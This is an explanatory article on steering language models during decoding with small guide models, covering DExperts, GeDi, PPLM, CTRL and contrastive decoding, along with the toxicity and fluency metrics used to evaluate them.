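# Steering large language models with small guide models: GeDi, DExperts and the methods that followed

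## What does it mean to steer a language model as it writes?

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model, a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, to write text with a chosen property, or *attribute*, such as a polite tone or a given topic. Some methods retrain the model. Others leave its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and adjust its predictions as it writes, which is what researchers usually mean by steering. From 2020 on, several groups made these adjustments with a *guide*, which is a much smaller language model or a pair of them. They use the guide to compare how likely each possible next word is in text with the attribute and in text without it, then shift the probabilities of the large model, called the *base model*, accordingly.

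*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) and *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) established the approach. Both teams steered models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families, which OpenAI had trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, so a user could not ask for a courteous answer and expect to get one. The measurements from 2019 to 2021 therefore do not show how often a present-day assistant fails, though they are still useful for comparing methods on plain text predictors.

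### From logits to words

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary that usually runs to tens of thousands. Given the text so far, the network produces one raw score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

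$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) uses the question "What is the capital of Australia?" as an example. A well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability and some probability to Sydney, Melbourne and other cities. Suppose, with invented figures and only three candidates, that the logits are 5 for Canberra, 3 for Sydney and 2 for Melbourne. The softmax then gives 84, 11 and 4 percent. Adding 2 to Sydney's logit multiplies its odds against Canberra by $e^2$, about 7.4, so the two cities now have 49 percent each. Methods that steer through the output all add numbers to logits in this way, but they differ in where the numbers come from.

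The program uses the probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

Always picking the most probable token (*greedy* decoding) answers the Australian question correctly but works badly for open-ended text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that when GPT-2 Large continued passages from the web, 74 percent of its greedy continuations ended in a repeating loop, against 0.3 percent of human ones. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities (*sampling*) avoids the loops, but it often picks unsuitable tokens, because there are tens of thousands of them and their tiny probabilities add up. If they hold 5 percent of the probability at each step, a passage of 20 tokens has a 64 percent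 chance of containing at least one, and every later prediction builds on the mistake.

The remedy is *truncation*, which discards improbable tokens before sampling. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. *Nucleus* or top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one. In the example, setting *p* to 0.9 keeps Canberra and Sydney and discards Melbourne. Truncation began as a rule of thumb, but *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later justified it by proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text.

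### What controlling an attribute asks for

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, state the task compactly. The base model defines a distribution $P(X)$ over texts, and the user wants $P(X \mid a)$, the same distribution restricted to texts with attribute $a$. Everything else should stay as it was: a formal English translation is worth little if it has lost the meaning of the Spanish. In principle one could let the model write freely and throw away every text without the attribute, but for an attribute that turns up once in a thousand texts this means writing about a thousand to keep one. Bayes' rule offers a way to do the selecting token by token:

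$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, a) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \; P(a \mid x_{\le t})$$

The base model supplies the first factor. The second is the probability of the attribute given the text so far plus the candidate token $x_t$, and a steering method has to estimate it for every candidate at every step. Most of the later work in this field is about how to do that with little computation.

Toxicity has drawn more work than any other attribute, because models learn it from the web text they are trained on. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran GPT-2's training documents through Perspective API, a widely deployed toxicity classifier, which marked 4.3 percent of them as toxic. At least 40,000 of the training documents had been shared on a single forum that Reddit later quarantined. GPT-2 also produced toxic text without a prompt: in sets of 100 unprompted texts, the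 most toxic one scored 0.65 on average, where 0.5 or more counts as toxic.

### The measurements

To test models under more realistic conditions, Gehman and colleagues built the collection of prompts that gave their paper its name. They took 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity in a large web corpus, cut each sentence in half, and kept the first half as a prompt. The prompts average about 12 tokens, and some 77,000 of the 100,000 are themselves non-toxic. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective scores every one from 0 to 1. (Whether that score tracks what people find offensive is disputed.) Two figures come out of this:

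- *Average maximum toxicity* is the score of the worst of the 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more.

On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an average maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger, scored 0.52 and 0.50, so size alone did not help. Both metrics describe the worst case in a batch of continuations, so they look more alarming than the rate for a single continuation. If every prompt carried the same risk and the continuations were independent, a toxicity probability of 0.48 would mean that about 2.6 percent of individual continuations were toxic. Both metrics therefore depend heavily on the number of continuations per prompt.

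A method could score zero on both by writing nonsense, so researchers also measure fluency, usually as *perplexity*. A reference language model assigns a probability to each of the $n$ tokens in the text, and perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that each token was, on average, as unlikely as one drawn from 25 equally likely tokens. Papers use lower perplexity as a sign of more fluent text, which is reasonable only within limits. Holtzman and colleagues found that human text had a perplexity of 12.4 under GPT-2 Large, while looping text from greedy decoding had a perplexity of 1.5. Yang and Klein measured a perplexity of 334 for the closing lines of Shakespeare's sonnets under the first GPT model. Perplexities from different reference models are also not comparable.

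Diversity is simpler to measure. *Distinct n-gram* scores (Dist-1, Dist-2, Dist-3) are the numbers of different single words, pairs and triples in a text, each divided by the text's length in words. "Good food and good service and good wine" has eight words, five of them different, so its Dist-1 is 0.63. It has six different pairs, so its Dist-2 is 0.75. Papers again differ in how they calculate the scores. Liu and colleagues pool the 25 continuations of one prompt, whereas *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) pools all the samples for a topic or sentiment. Larger pools contain more repeats.

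### Four ways to control a model, and what each costs

**Training with control codes.** Keskar and colleagues at Salesforce Research trained a model called CTRL from scratch with a label, or *control code*, in front of every training text. The code names the text's source, such as Wikipedia, a particular Reddit forum, or Amazon reviews with a given star rating. The model learns to predict each token from the code and the preceding tokens, which makes it a *class-conditional language model*. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL writes a scene with a scream in it under the code for horror, and a satisfied customer's four-star review under the code for reviews.

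Training CTRL, which has 1.63 billion parameters, on 140 gigabytes of text took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, and the set of codes was then fixed. Each code also steers the model toward the kind of source it labels, such as product reviews or Wikipedia. When Liu and colleagues used a five-star review code to get positive text, 62 percent of CTRL's continuations were positive, on prompts that GPT-2 continued positively half the time. Even a code for a respectable source can produce toxic text. With the Wikipedia code, CTRL still had a toxicity probability of 0.44 on non-toxic prompts.

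**Further training on selected text.** Domain-adaptive pretraining, or DAPT, continues training an existing model on text of the desired kind. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, developed it to make a model better at classifying specialist documents, and used between 2 and 8 billion tokens for each subject area. Gehman and colleagues used it to reduce toxicity by training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web documents. Toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23. The same procedure with toxic documents raised it to 0.77, so the reduction came from the choice of text rather than from the extra training itself.

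The finished model writes as fast as the original. But someone has to repeat the training for each attribute and each new base model, and larger models take more computation to train. For detoxification, Liu and colleagues used a relatively small dataset of 63 million tokens, the least toxic 2 percent of their corpus.

**Gradient updates at every step.** Dathathri and colleagues, most of them at Uber AI, left the weights untouched and altered the model's *hidden states*, the internal numbers in which it stores its reading of the text so far. Their method, PPLM, attaches a very small classifier to those states, with about a thousand parameters per attribute, or simply uses a list of topic words. At each token PPLM goes through the following steps:

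1. The model reads the text, and the classifier estimates how likely the attribute is.
2. A backward pass computes the direction in which the stored states would have to move to make the attribute more likely.
3. The program nudges the states in that direction, 3 to 10 times over, with a penalty for straying far from the unmodified predictions.
4. The model predicts again from the altered states, and the program samples a token.

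Human judges found 47 percent of the texts written with PPLM on topic, against 11 percent for plain GPT-2. The share judged to have the intended sentiment rose from 19 to 40 percent, but rated fluency dropped from 3.5 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. PPLM is also slow because it makes repeated passes through a large model. Krause and colleagues measured 3.1 seconds per token on GPT-2 XL with PPLM, against 0.06 without it.

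On toxicity, two tests of PPLM disagree. The table gives toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts.

| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| DAPT | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| PPLM | 0.17 | 0.52 |

PPLM is the best method in the first test but has no effect in the second. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of continuations sampled. Because PPLM was so slow, Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt from it instead of 25, and the worst of 10 tends to be milder than the worst of 25. If every continuation carried a 2.6 percent risk, plain GPT-2's score would fall from 0.48 with 25 continuations to about 0.23 with 10. Prompts differ in risk, so the real drop would be smaller. Liu and colleagues drew all 25, but they also used a larger base model and had to retrain the classifier for it. The number of continuations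 may therefore not explain the whole difference, but it still makes PPLM's score of 0.17 in the first test unreliable.

**Scoring the candidates.** *Weighted decoding* works on the output alone. It adds a bonus or a penalty to the log-probability of each candidate word $w$, where $f$ measures some feature of the word and $\lambda$ sets how much the feature counts:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid x_{<t}) + \lambda f(w)$$

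Steering with features that a program can look up in a list takes almost no computation, but it controls little more than word choice. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) rewarded a chatbot for using rarer words. At a moderate weight, the chatbot asked a law student how long they had been studying, but at a high weight it produced fragments from several languages. A penalty on question words, meant to stop the chatbot from asking too many questions, also discouraged the sentence "I'm learning how to knit". Gehman and colleagues tested two versions for reducing toxicity. Banning a list of offensive words lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability from 0.48 to 0.43, and learning an adjustment for each token in the vocabulary, fixed across contexts, lowered it to 0.39.

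A classifier that reads the whole text can take context into account, but this again requires a lot of computation. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, kept ten draft continuations at once, extended each with its ten most likely next words, and had a set of classifiers score all hundred results at nearly every step. Krause and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier needs one pass for each token in the vocabulary, so scoring every option for a single word takes tens of thousands of passes. Yang and Klein reduced the computation by scoring only the 200 candidates that the base model ranked highest.

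Weighted decoding also performed poorly. In tests by Dathathri and colleagues, judges rated 36 percent of its texts as on topic, compared with 48 percent for PPLM. Only 19 percent of its texts had the intended sentiment, compared with 61 percent for PPLM. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting a model's hidden states works better than reweighting its output. GeDi and DExperts returned to reweighting the output, but took the weights from small language models. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary in a single pass, and a small one does so quickly.

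## How does the ratio between two small models steer a large one?

By Bayes' rule, a steering method only needs to estimate the probability of the attribute given the text so far plus each candidate token. Two small language models can provide this estimate. Researchers train one, the *expert*, on text with the attribute and the other, the *anti-expert*, on text without it. Both receive the same unfinished text as the base model and predict its next token. Below, $P^+$, $P^-$ and $P$ are the predictions of the expert, the anti-expert and the base model.

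### From Bayes' rule to a likelihood ratio

The derivation is easiest in terms of odds. If a text has the attribute with probability 0.75, the odds in its favor are 0.75 to 0.25, or 3. Suppose that every text comes either from the source that the expert models or from the one that the anti-expert models. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a text has attribute $a$ rather than lacking it ($\bar a$) after $t$ tokens:

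$$\frac{P(a \mid x_{\le t})}{P(\bar a \mid x_{\le t})} = \frac{P(a)}{P(\bar a)} \prod_{j=1}^{t} \frac{P^+(x_j \mid x_{<j})}{P^-(x_j \mid x_{<j})}$$

Each factor in the product is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of one token under the expert divided by its probability under the anti-expert. Each new token multiplies the running odds by its ratio. For example, a token that is 2.5 times as likely under the expert turns even odds into 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71 percent, while one that is equally likely under both leaves the odds unchanged. The earlier tokens are the same for every candidate, so the candidates differ only in the last ratio.

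Bayes' rule multiplies the base model's prediction by the probability of the attribute, which is the odds divided by one plus the odds. GeDi converts the odds to a probability in this way, while DExperts multiplies by the ratio itself. The two methods agree when the odds are very low, because a small probability is almost equal to its odds. They differ once the text clearly has the attribute. At odds of 1,000 to 1, a ratio of 2.5 hardly changes the probability, so Bayes' rule leaves the base model's prediction nearly unchanged, while DExperts still applies the full ratio, as it would at the first word.

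### The DExperts rule

Liu and colleagues write the rule in terms of logits, where $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the scores from the base model, the expert and the anti-expert:

$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\right)$$

A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant that is the same for every token, and the softmax removes such constants. Adding and subtracting logits therefore amounts to multiplying and dividing probabilities, which gives the same rule in a second form:

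$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P^+(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^-(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent α is the *control strength*. At zero, the base model's output is unchanged, and higher values increase the guide's influence. All three models need the same vocabulary because the subtraction is done separately for each token in the vocabulary.

The rule is a variant of the *product of experts*, which Hinton (2002) proposed in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* for combining several simple models. The models' predictions are usually averaged, but an average can never be sharper than the sharpest model in it. Hinton instead multiplied the predictions and rescaled the result to sum to one, so an outcome needs a reasonable probability under every model. In one of his examples, one expert covers tense agreement in a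 sentence and another covers agreement between subject and verb. Each can be vague about everything else, because their product satisfies both conditions. Hinton also noted that the factors need only be positive and don't have to be probabilities. This allows division by an anti-expert.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". No list of banned words would include "her", but here it probably leads to violence, whereas "his" could lead to "his coat". The table shows the arithmetic for only three candidate words, using invented probabilities.

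| Next word | Base model | Expert (non-toxic) | Anti-expert (toxic) | Ratio | Result, α = 1 | Result, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| her | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| some | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

For "his" at α = 1, the program multiplies 0.30 by 2.5 to get 0.75. The other two products are 0.26 and 0.20, and dividing all three by their total, 1.21, gives the column of results. At α = 2, the program squares the ratios before multiplying. "Some" gains nothing from the increase in α from 1 to 2, even though its ratio is 2, because the ratio for "his" is higher and the probabilities must sum to one.

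### What the subtraction removes

The expert's probabilities mostly reflect how common a word is in English. The base model's probabilities already reflect this too, so multiplying them by the expert's alone, without the anti-expert, counts it twice. In the example, this gives 0.43 for "his", 0.51 for "her" and 0.06 for "some". "Her" remains the most likely word, and "some" becomes less likely even though it is twice as likely in non-toxic text as in toxic text.

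Dividing by the anti-expert removes whatever the two small models have in common. Suppose that each model's probability for a token is a shared factor $D$ times a factor that depends on the attribute, $A^+$ or $A^-$. Then

$$\frac{P^+}{P^-} = \frac{D \cdot A^+}{D \cdot A^-} = \frac{A^+}{A^-}$$

up to a constant, and $D$ is gone. One thing that $D$ contains is the subject matter of the training text. Krause and colleagues give the example of a guide trained on film reviews to recognize sentiment. Both of its classes make "cinematic" a likely next word, whatever the prompt is about, and the ratio cancels this out.

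Gaps in the small models' knowledge can cancel in the same way. If neither has learned the capital of Australia and both give Canberra a probability of 20 percent, the ratio is 1 and the large model's probability stays at 84 percent.

The cancellation works only if the two small models resemble each other in everything except the attribute, so Liu and colleagues trained the non-toxic expert and the toxic anti-expert on comments from the same public collection. A comment went to the anti-expert if at least half of its labelers called it toxic, and to the expert if none did. The expert is meant to sound like the toxic comments in every other respect, not to be free of prejudice, which they consider impossible for a language model. The match is imperfect because the expert had about 92 million tokens to learn from and the anti-expert about 10 million. Any resulting difference between the models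 stays in the ratio, and α magnifies it along with the attribute.

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues used two sets of fewer than 5,000 film reviews each. An example in their slides uses the prompt "Trust in automation can only evolve from". On its own, the positive expert continues as if reviewing a film, with the emotions and ideas at the heart of the story. When the pair steers GPT-2, it produces a continuation that stays on the subject, in which trust evolves from "experience and research".

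Stronger evidence for subtracting comes from two earlier uses of the same formula outside text control. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Differential Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted a German-to-English translation system trained on legal texts to translate medical ones. They trained one language model on medical English and another on legal English, subtracted the legal model's log-probabilities from the medical model's, and added the result to the translation system's. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, adapted a speech recognizer trained on YouTube videos to transcribe spoken search queries. The recognizer had about 340 million parameters. They used two language models of about 30 million parameters each, one trained on transcripts of search queries and the other on the recognizer's own YouTube transcripts.

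Both teams also tested the simpler method of adding only the model for the new kind of text. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much it overlaps with a human one.

| | Unadapted system | Plus the new-domain model alone | Plus the difference between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, law to medicine (BLEU, higher is better) | 13.60 | 13.74 | 16.39 |
| Speech, YouTube to search queries (words wrong, lower is better) | 17.5% | 14.5% | 12.5% |

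In translation, nearly all the gain came from the subtraction. In speech recognition, adding the new-domain model alone helped, but subtracting the old-domain model as well helped more.

The whole approach rests on the assumption that the difference between two small models resembles the difference between two larger models that nobody has trained. Dou and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on 100 words common in both law and medicine. They found that the difference between their legal and medical language models was roughly correlated with the difference between legal and medical translation systems. But these were all small networks of a similar design, so the result is only weak evidence that a difference would carry over to a much larger model.

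### How hard to push

With α = 1, the formula sometimes follows exactly from Bayes' rule. McDermott and colleagues derive it by assuming that their models are accurate and that a given sentence sounds much the same in a video as in a search query. On their tuning data, however, half weight worked better than full weight. The error rate was 13.1 percent with both language models at half weight, 16.3 percent with both at full weight, and 18 percent without them.

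By contrast, Liu and colleagues used α = 2 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment. Because α is an exponent, its effect grows quickly. In the three-word example, the odds of "his" against "her" rise by a factor of 5.8 at α = 1, 34 at α = 2 and about 280 at α = 3.2. Liu and colleagues chose their values by plotting the attribute against perplexity. For sentiment, they stopped where further gains began to reduce fluency more.

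A strength other than 1 has no direct interpretation in Bayes' rule. Yang and Klein could have scaled their classifier's output in the same way, but decided against it for this reason. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, offer a different justification, which holds for any strength. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

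$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x Q(x) \log \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

They prove that adding up the log-probabilities of several models with weights, some of which may be negative, gives the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of divergences from those models. With the weights of DExperts (1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert), most of the terms cancel, and the rule turns out to pick the distribution $Q$ that minimizes

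$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \;-\; \alpha \sum_x Q(x) \log\frac{P^+(x)}{P^-(x)}$$

The first term is the distance from the base model, and the sum after α is the average log-ratio of the tokens the model will write. DExperts therefore stays as close to the base model as possible for the average log-ratio it reaches, and α sets how much extra distance is allowed for each further unit of log-ratio. The proof covers one token at a time, so it does not guarantee that a whole text will have the attribute. It also does not guarantee that the log-ratio tracks what a reader would call toxic.

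### Why unlikely tokens have to go first

Suppose the example had a fourth candidate, a rare token with a probability of 0.001 under the base model, 0.01 under the expert and 0.0001 under the anti-expert. All three probabilities are low, but the expert's is 100 times the anti-expert's. At α = 1, the token would receive about 8 percent of the probability. At α = 2, the program multiplies 0.001 by 100 squared, or 10,000, so the token receives about 81 percent and "his" receives 15 percent.

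An ordinary product of experts can't mistakenly raise a token's score, because it only multiplies the score by probabilities, which never exceed 1. Dividing by a probability can raise the score by any factor. The smallest probabilities produce the largest factors, and they are also the ones a model has had the fewest examples to learn from.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that subtracts a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. The paper reports a prompt for which "1961" and "Hawaii" were plausible next words, but the token with the largest difference in the whole vocabulary was "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of 3 in a billion, nearly 40,000 times the small model's 8 in 100 trillion.

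DExperts avoids the problem by truncating before it steers:

1. The base model computes its logits, and the program finds the top-k or top-p set of tokens.
2. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity.
3. It adds α times the difference between the expert's and the anti-expert's logits.
4. It applies the softmax and samples from the result, with no further truncation.

Truncation sets a discarded token's score to minus infinity, so adding a finite number later cannot bring it back. In the example, truncating first with *p* set to 0.95 keeps the three ordinary words and drops the rare fourth one. Truncating after step 3 would keep the rare token, because by then it is the most probable.

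The drawback is that the guide can only choose among words that are already likely under the base model. Liu and colleagues set *p* to 0.9, so if the base model gives a single word a probability above 90 percent, only that word remains and the guide has no influence at that step, however toxic the word is.

### Steering with an anti-expert alone

Sometimes only examples of unwanted text are available. In that case the base model can take the place of the expert. Substituting $z$ for $z^+$ gives

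$$\tilde P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \text{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^-\right)$$

In the example at α = 2, "his" now has a probability of 0.56, "her" 0.36 and "some" 0.08. Probability shifts in the right direction, but less than with the full pair, which left "her" with 0.05. Liu and colleagues used an anti-expert of the same size as the base model here, so the two did not differ in size, but they did differ in training data. The base model had learned from web pages and the anti-expert from online comments, so the subtraction penalizes the style of online comments as well as their toxicity. Steering sentiment this way has a further problem, because text that avoids sounding negative can be neutral rather than positive.

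Contrastive decoding, the method that produced "NetMessage", has nearly the same formula, but Li and colleagues used it to improve writing in general, and neither of their models was trained on an attribute. Their "expert" is the large model itself, for instance one with 13 billion parameters, and their "amateur" is a model from the same family with 125 million. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so subtracting the amateur's predictions reduces both problems.

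Contrastive decoding also needs truncation, and keeps only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the most likely one. This excludes rare tokens and also stops bad continuations from outscoring obvious ones. For example, after "unic", the token "orn" has a probability of about 0.99 under both models, so the difference between them is almost zero and many bad continuations would score higher. The cut-off removes those continuations and leaves "orn" as the only candidate.

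O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote contrastive decoding as $(1+\beta)z - \beta z^-$, which is the anti-expert-only formula with the amateur as anti-expert. They tested it on grade-school math problems with a 65-billion-parameter model and a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur. Accuracy rose from 51.0 percent to 57.7 percent at β = 0.25 but fell to 44.6 percent at β = 1. A 7-billion-parameter amateur made the results worse. The two models share their training data and differ in size, so the subtraction emphasizes what the larger one has learned beyond the smaller. Subtracting a small toxic anti-expert from a large base model would likewise shift the text away from both toxicity and the tendencies of small models.

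Plain subtraction also changes the probabilities of tokens that have little to do with the attribute. Dekoninck and colleagues restrict the penalty to tokens that are more likely under the toxic model than under the base model. They tested this by having Llama-2-13b reply to 2,000 toxic messages from 4chan. The anti-expert was the same model prompted to write toxic text. Plain subtraction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.29 to 0.21. The restricted version lowered it to 0.20 and had a perplexity of 11.1, compared with 12.7 for plain subtraction.

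### Reversing the guide and combining several

A negative α swaps the roles of the expert and the anti-expert. At α = −1 in the example, "her" rises from 0.60 to 0.89. Liu and colleagues used one pair of sentiment models to write positive text at α = 3.2 and negative text at α = −3.2. In a small trial, they also replaced GPT-2 with BART, a model that can reproduce a sentence it is given, and set α to −3.5. BART rewrote a sentence praising oat milk as tasty and good for the environment into one calling it toxic and bad for the environment. With a detoxifying pair, a negative α steers the model toward abuse, a risk that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

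The formula also extends to several attributes, with one ratio for each:

$$\tilde P \;\propto\; P \prod_{i=1}^{k} \left(\frac{P_i^+}{P_i^-}\right)^{\alpha_i}$$

Liu and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not try it. Multiplying the ratios is justified if the attributes are independent of one another given the text. Yang and Klein relied on that assumption when they added the log-probabilities of three classifiers, for meter, rhyme and the end of a sentence. With all three classifiers, 44 percent of the lines GPT-2 wrote to complete Shakespeare's couplets met every condition, compared with none without them.

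Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, work out when such a combination is exactly right. They use the untuned base model as the anti-expert for every expert and set each α to 1. With a single expert, the base model cancels and the formula returns the expert. With two, suppose that one expert copies a string of letters but changes every A to B, the other changes every C to D, and the base model only copies. At an A, the second expert gives the same probabilities as the base model, so its ratio is 1 and the combined model follows the first expert. At a C, the roles are reversed, so the combined model makes both changes. They prove that the combination is exactly right whenever at most one expert differs from the base model at each step.

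Real attributes are seldom so easy to separate. Kumar and colleagues combined Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with two tuned versions of it, one for mathematics and one for programming. The combination scored 30.5 on a programming test, where the programming expert alone scored 24.4. On grade-school math it scored 41.2, against 50.2 for the mathematics expert and 3.2 for the base model. With more than two experts, text quality dropped sharply because the combined model became inconsistent about when to stop. At the end of a text, several tuned models probably differ from the base model at once, so their ratios multiply instead of canceling.

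## How does GeDi classify every possible next word?

Krause and colleagues use one small guide model, whereas DExperts needs two. The guide is a class-conditional language model like CTRL, but much smaller. It predicts text with the attribute after one control code and text without it after another, so running it once with each code gives both likelihoods in the ratio. GeDi is short for *generative discriminator*, a model that can generate text of each class and that the method uses to classify text. In the main experiments, the guide had 345 million parameters and the base model, GPT-2 XL, had 1.5 billion.

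### Two passes instead of fifty thousand

An ordinary classifier has to process each candidate continuation separately, so it would need 50,257 passes per step to cover every token in GPT-2's vocabulary. GeDi's guide needs two, one per control code, because a language model computes a probability for every candidate token in one pass.

Turning the two lists of probabilities into class probabilities takes only a little arithmetic per token. Each step of GeDi runs as follows:

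1. The guide reads the text so far after the wanted code $c$ and again after the unwanted code $\bar c$, and predicts the next token both times.
2. For each candidate, the program multiplies the two predictions by the likelihoods of the earlier tokens under the same codes, which it has kept from previous steps.
3. Bayes' rule turns the two products into the probability that the text, with this candidate added, belongs to the wanted class.
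4. The program raises this class probability to a power ω and multiplies it by the base model's probability for the candidate.
5. A filter removes candidates with low class probabilities, and the program picks a token from the rest.

Step 3 departs from the textbook rule in one respect. Multiplied over many tokens, even weak evidence becomes near certainty. If every token is 1.2 times as likely under the wanted code, the odds after 50 tokens are about 9,000 to 1. GeDi therefore averages the evidence over the length of the text, $t$, and multiplies the average by a learned scale $s$:

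$$P(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid c)^{s/t}}{P(c)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid c)^{s/t} + P(\bar c)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid \bar c)^{s/t}}$$

The prior $P(c)$ is the probability of the class before the guide processes any text. With $s = 5$ and equal priors, the same 50 tokens give odds of 2.5 to 1, or a class probability of 71 percent.

Step 4 then combines guide and base model:

$$P_\omega(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(c \mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

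At ω = 1 this is Bayes' rule with an averaged class probability. Higher values steer harder.

The filter in step 5 works like nucleus sampling, but ranks tokens by class probability instead of next-token probability. It keeps the highest-ranked tokens until their total probability under $P_\omega$ is at least ρ. It also keeps every token whose class probability is above a threshold τ, so that it does not discard acceptable words just because others rank higher. It then sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales those of the tokens it kept.

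The three-word example with "he grabbed" shows the effect of each step. Suppose the candidate is the tenth token, the first nine were equally likely under both codes, and $s$ is 5. The ratios in the odds are then raised to the power of one half. The last column uses ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.8. All figures are invented.

| Next word | Base model | Ratio | Class probability | Result, ω = 1 | Result, ω = 5 | After the filter |
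|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| his | 0.30 | 2.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| her | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0 |
| some | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

At ω = 1, "her" is still the most likely word. At ω = 5 it no longer is, and the filter then removes it because "his" and "some" rank higher and together hold 85 percent of the probability.

Because the class probability cannot exceed 1, GeDi boosts rare tokens with abnormally high scores less than a raw ratio would. A token with a base probability of 0.001 and a ratio of 100 would end up with a probability of about 2 percent under GeDi, compared with 8 percent under DExperts without truncation at α = 1. The filter does not remove such tokens, because their very high ratios put them at the top of its ranking.

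### How the pressure changes along a text

In DExperts the control strength α is the same at every step. GeDi has no such constant, but one can work out what its settings amount to. Let $p$ be the current class probability. A small change in the logarithm of a candidate's likelihood ratio changes the logarithm of its score by

$$\alpha_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\omega\, s\,(1-p)}{t}$$

times as much. In the example this comes to 1.25. By the fortieth token it would be 0.31 if $p$ were still one half, because a new token now contributes only a fortieth of the average. This is one reason why ω has to be well above 1.

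The factor $1-p$ comes from Bayes' rule and makes the guide's influence fade once the text clearly has the attribute. This works well for sentiment, because a review that is already glowing needs no more praise. It works less well for toxicity, because one slur can make a long and otherwise polite text offensive, yet a single late word barely changes the averaged class probability. A high ω partly compensates for this, but it also strengthens the steering near the beginning of the text.

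### Why language models make weaker classifiers

GeDi depends on how well the guide can tell the two classes apart, and a language model is not the obvious choice for that. It is trained to predict every word of a text, including words that have no bearing on the class, while a *discriminative* classifier is trained only to output the right label. Statisticians have long known that *generative* classifiers, which model the text of each class and then apply Bayes' rule, are at a disadvantage.

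Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001) compared two simple methods that use the same features, such as whether a particular word appears. Naive Bayes, the generative method, estimates how often each feature occurs in each class and treats the features as independent. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, fits a weight for each feature directly to the labels. Both draw a straight boundary between the classes. With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the best such boundary, so naive Bayes can at most equal it.

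With limited data, naive Bayes may do better than logistic regression. Logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of features, $n$, to come close to its best performance. Naive Bayes needs a number that grows only with $\log n$ under certain conditions, chiefly that most features carry some information about the class and are not too strongly correlated. It needs fewer because each of its parameters is a simple frequency that can be estimated separately. Ng and Jordan therefore expected the generative method to lead on small datasets and the discriminative one to overtake it on large ones. Xue and Titterington's *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* (2008) used further experiments and simulations to question whether the two regimes are so distinct.

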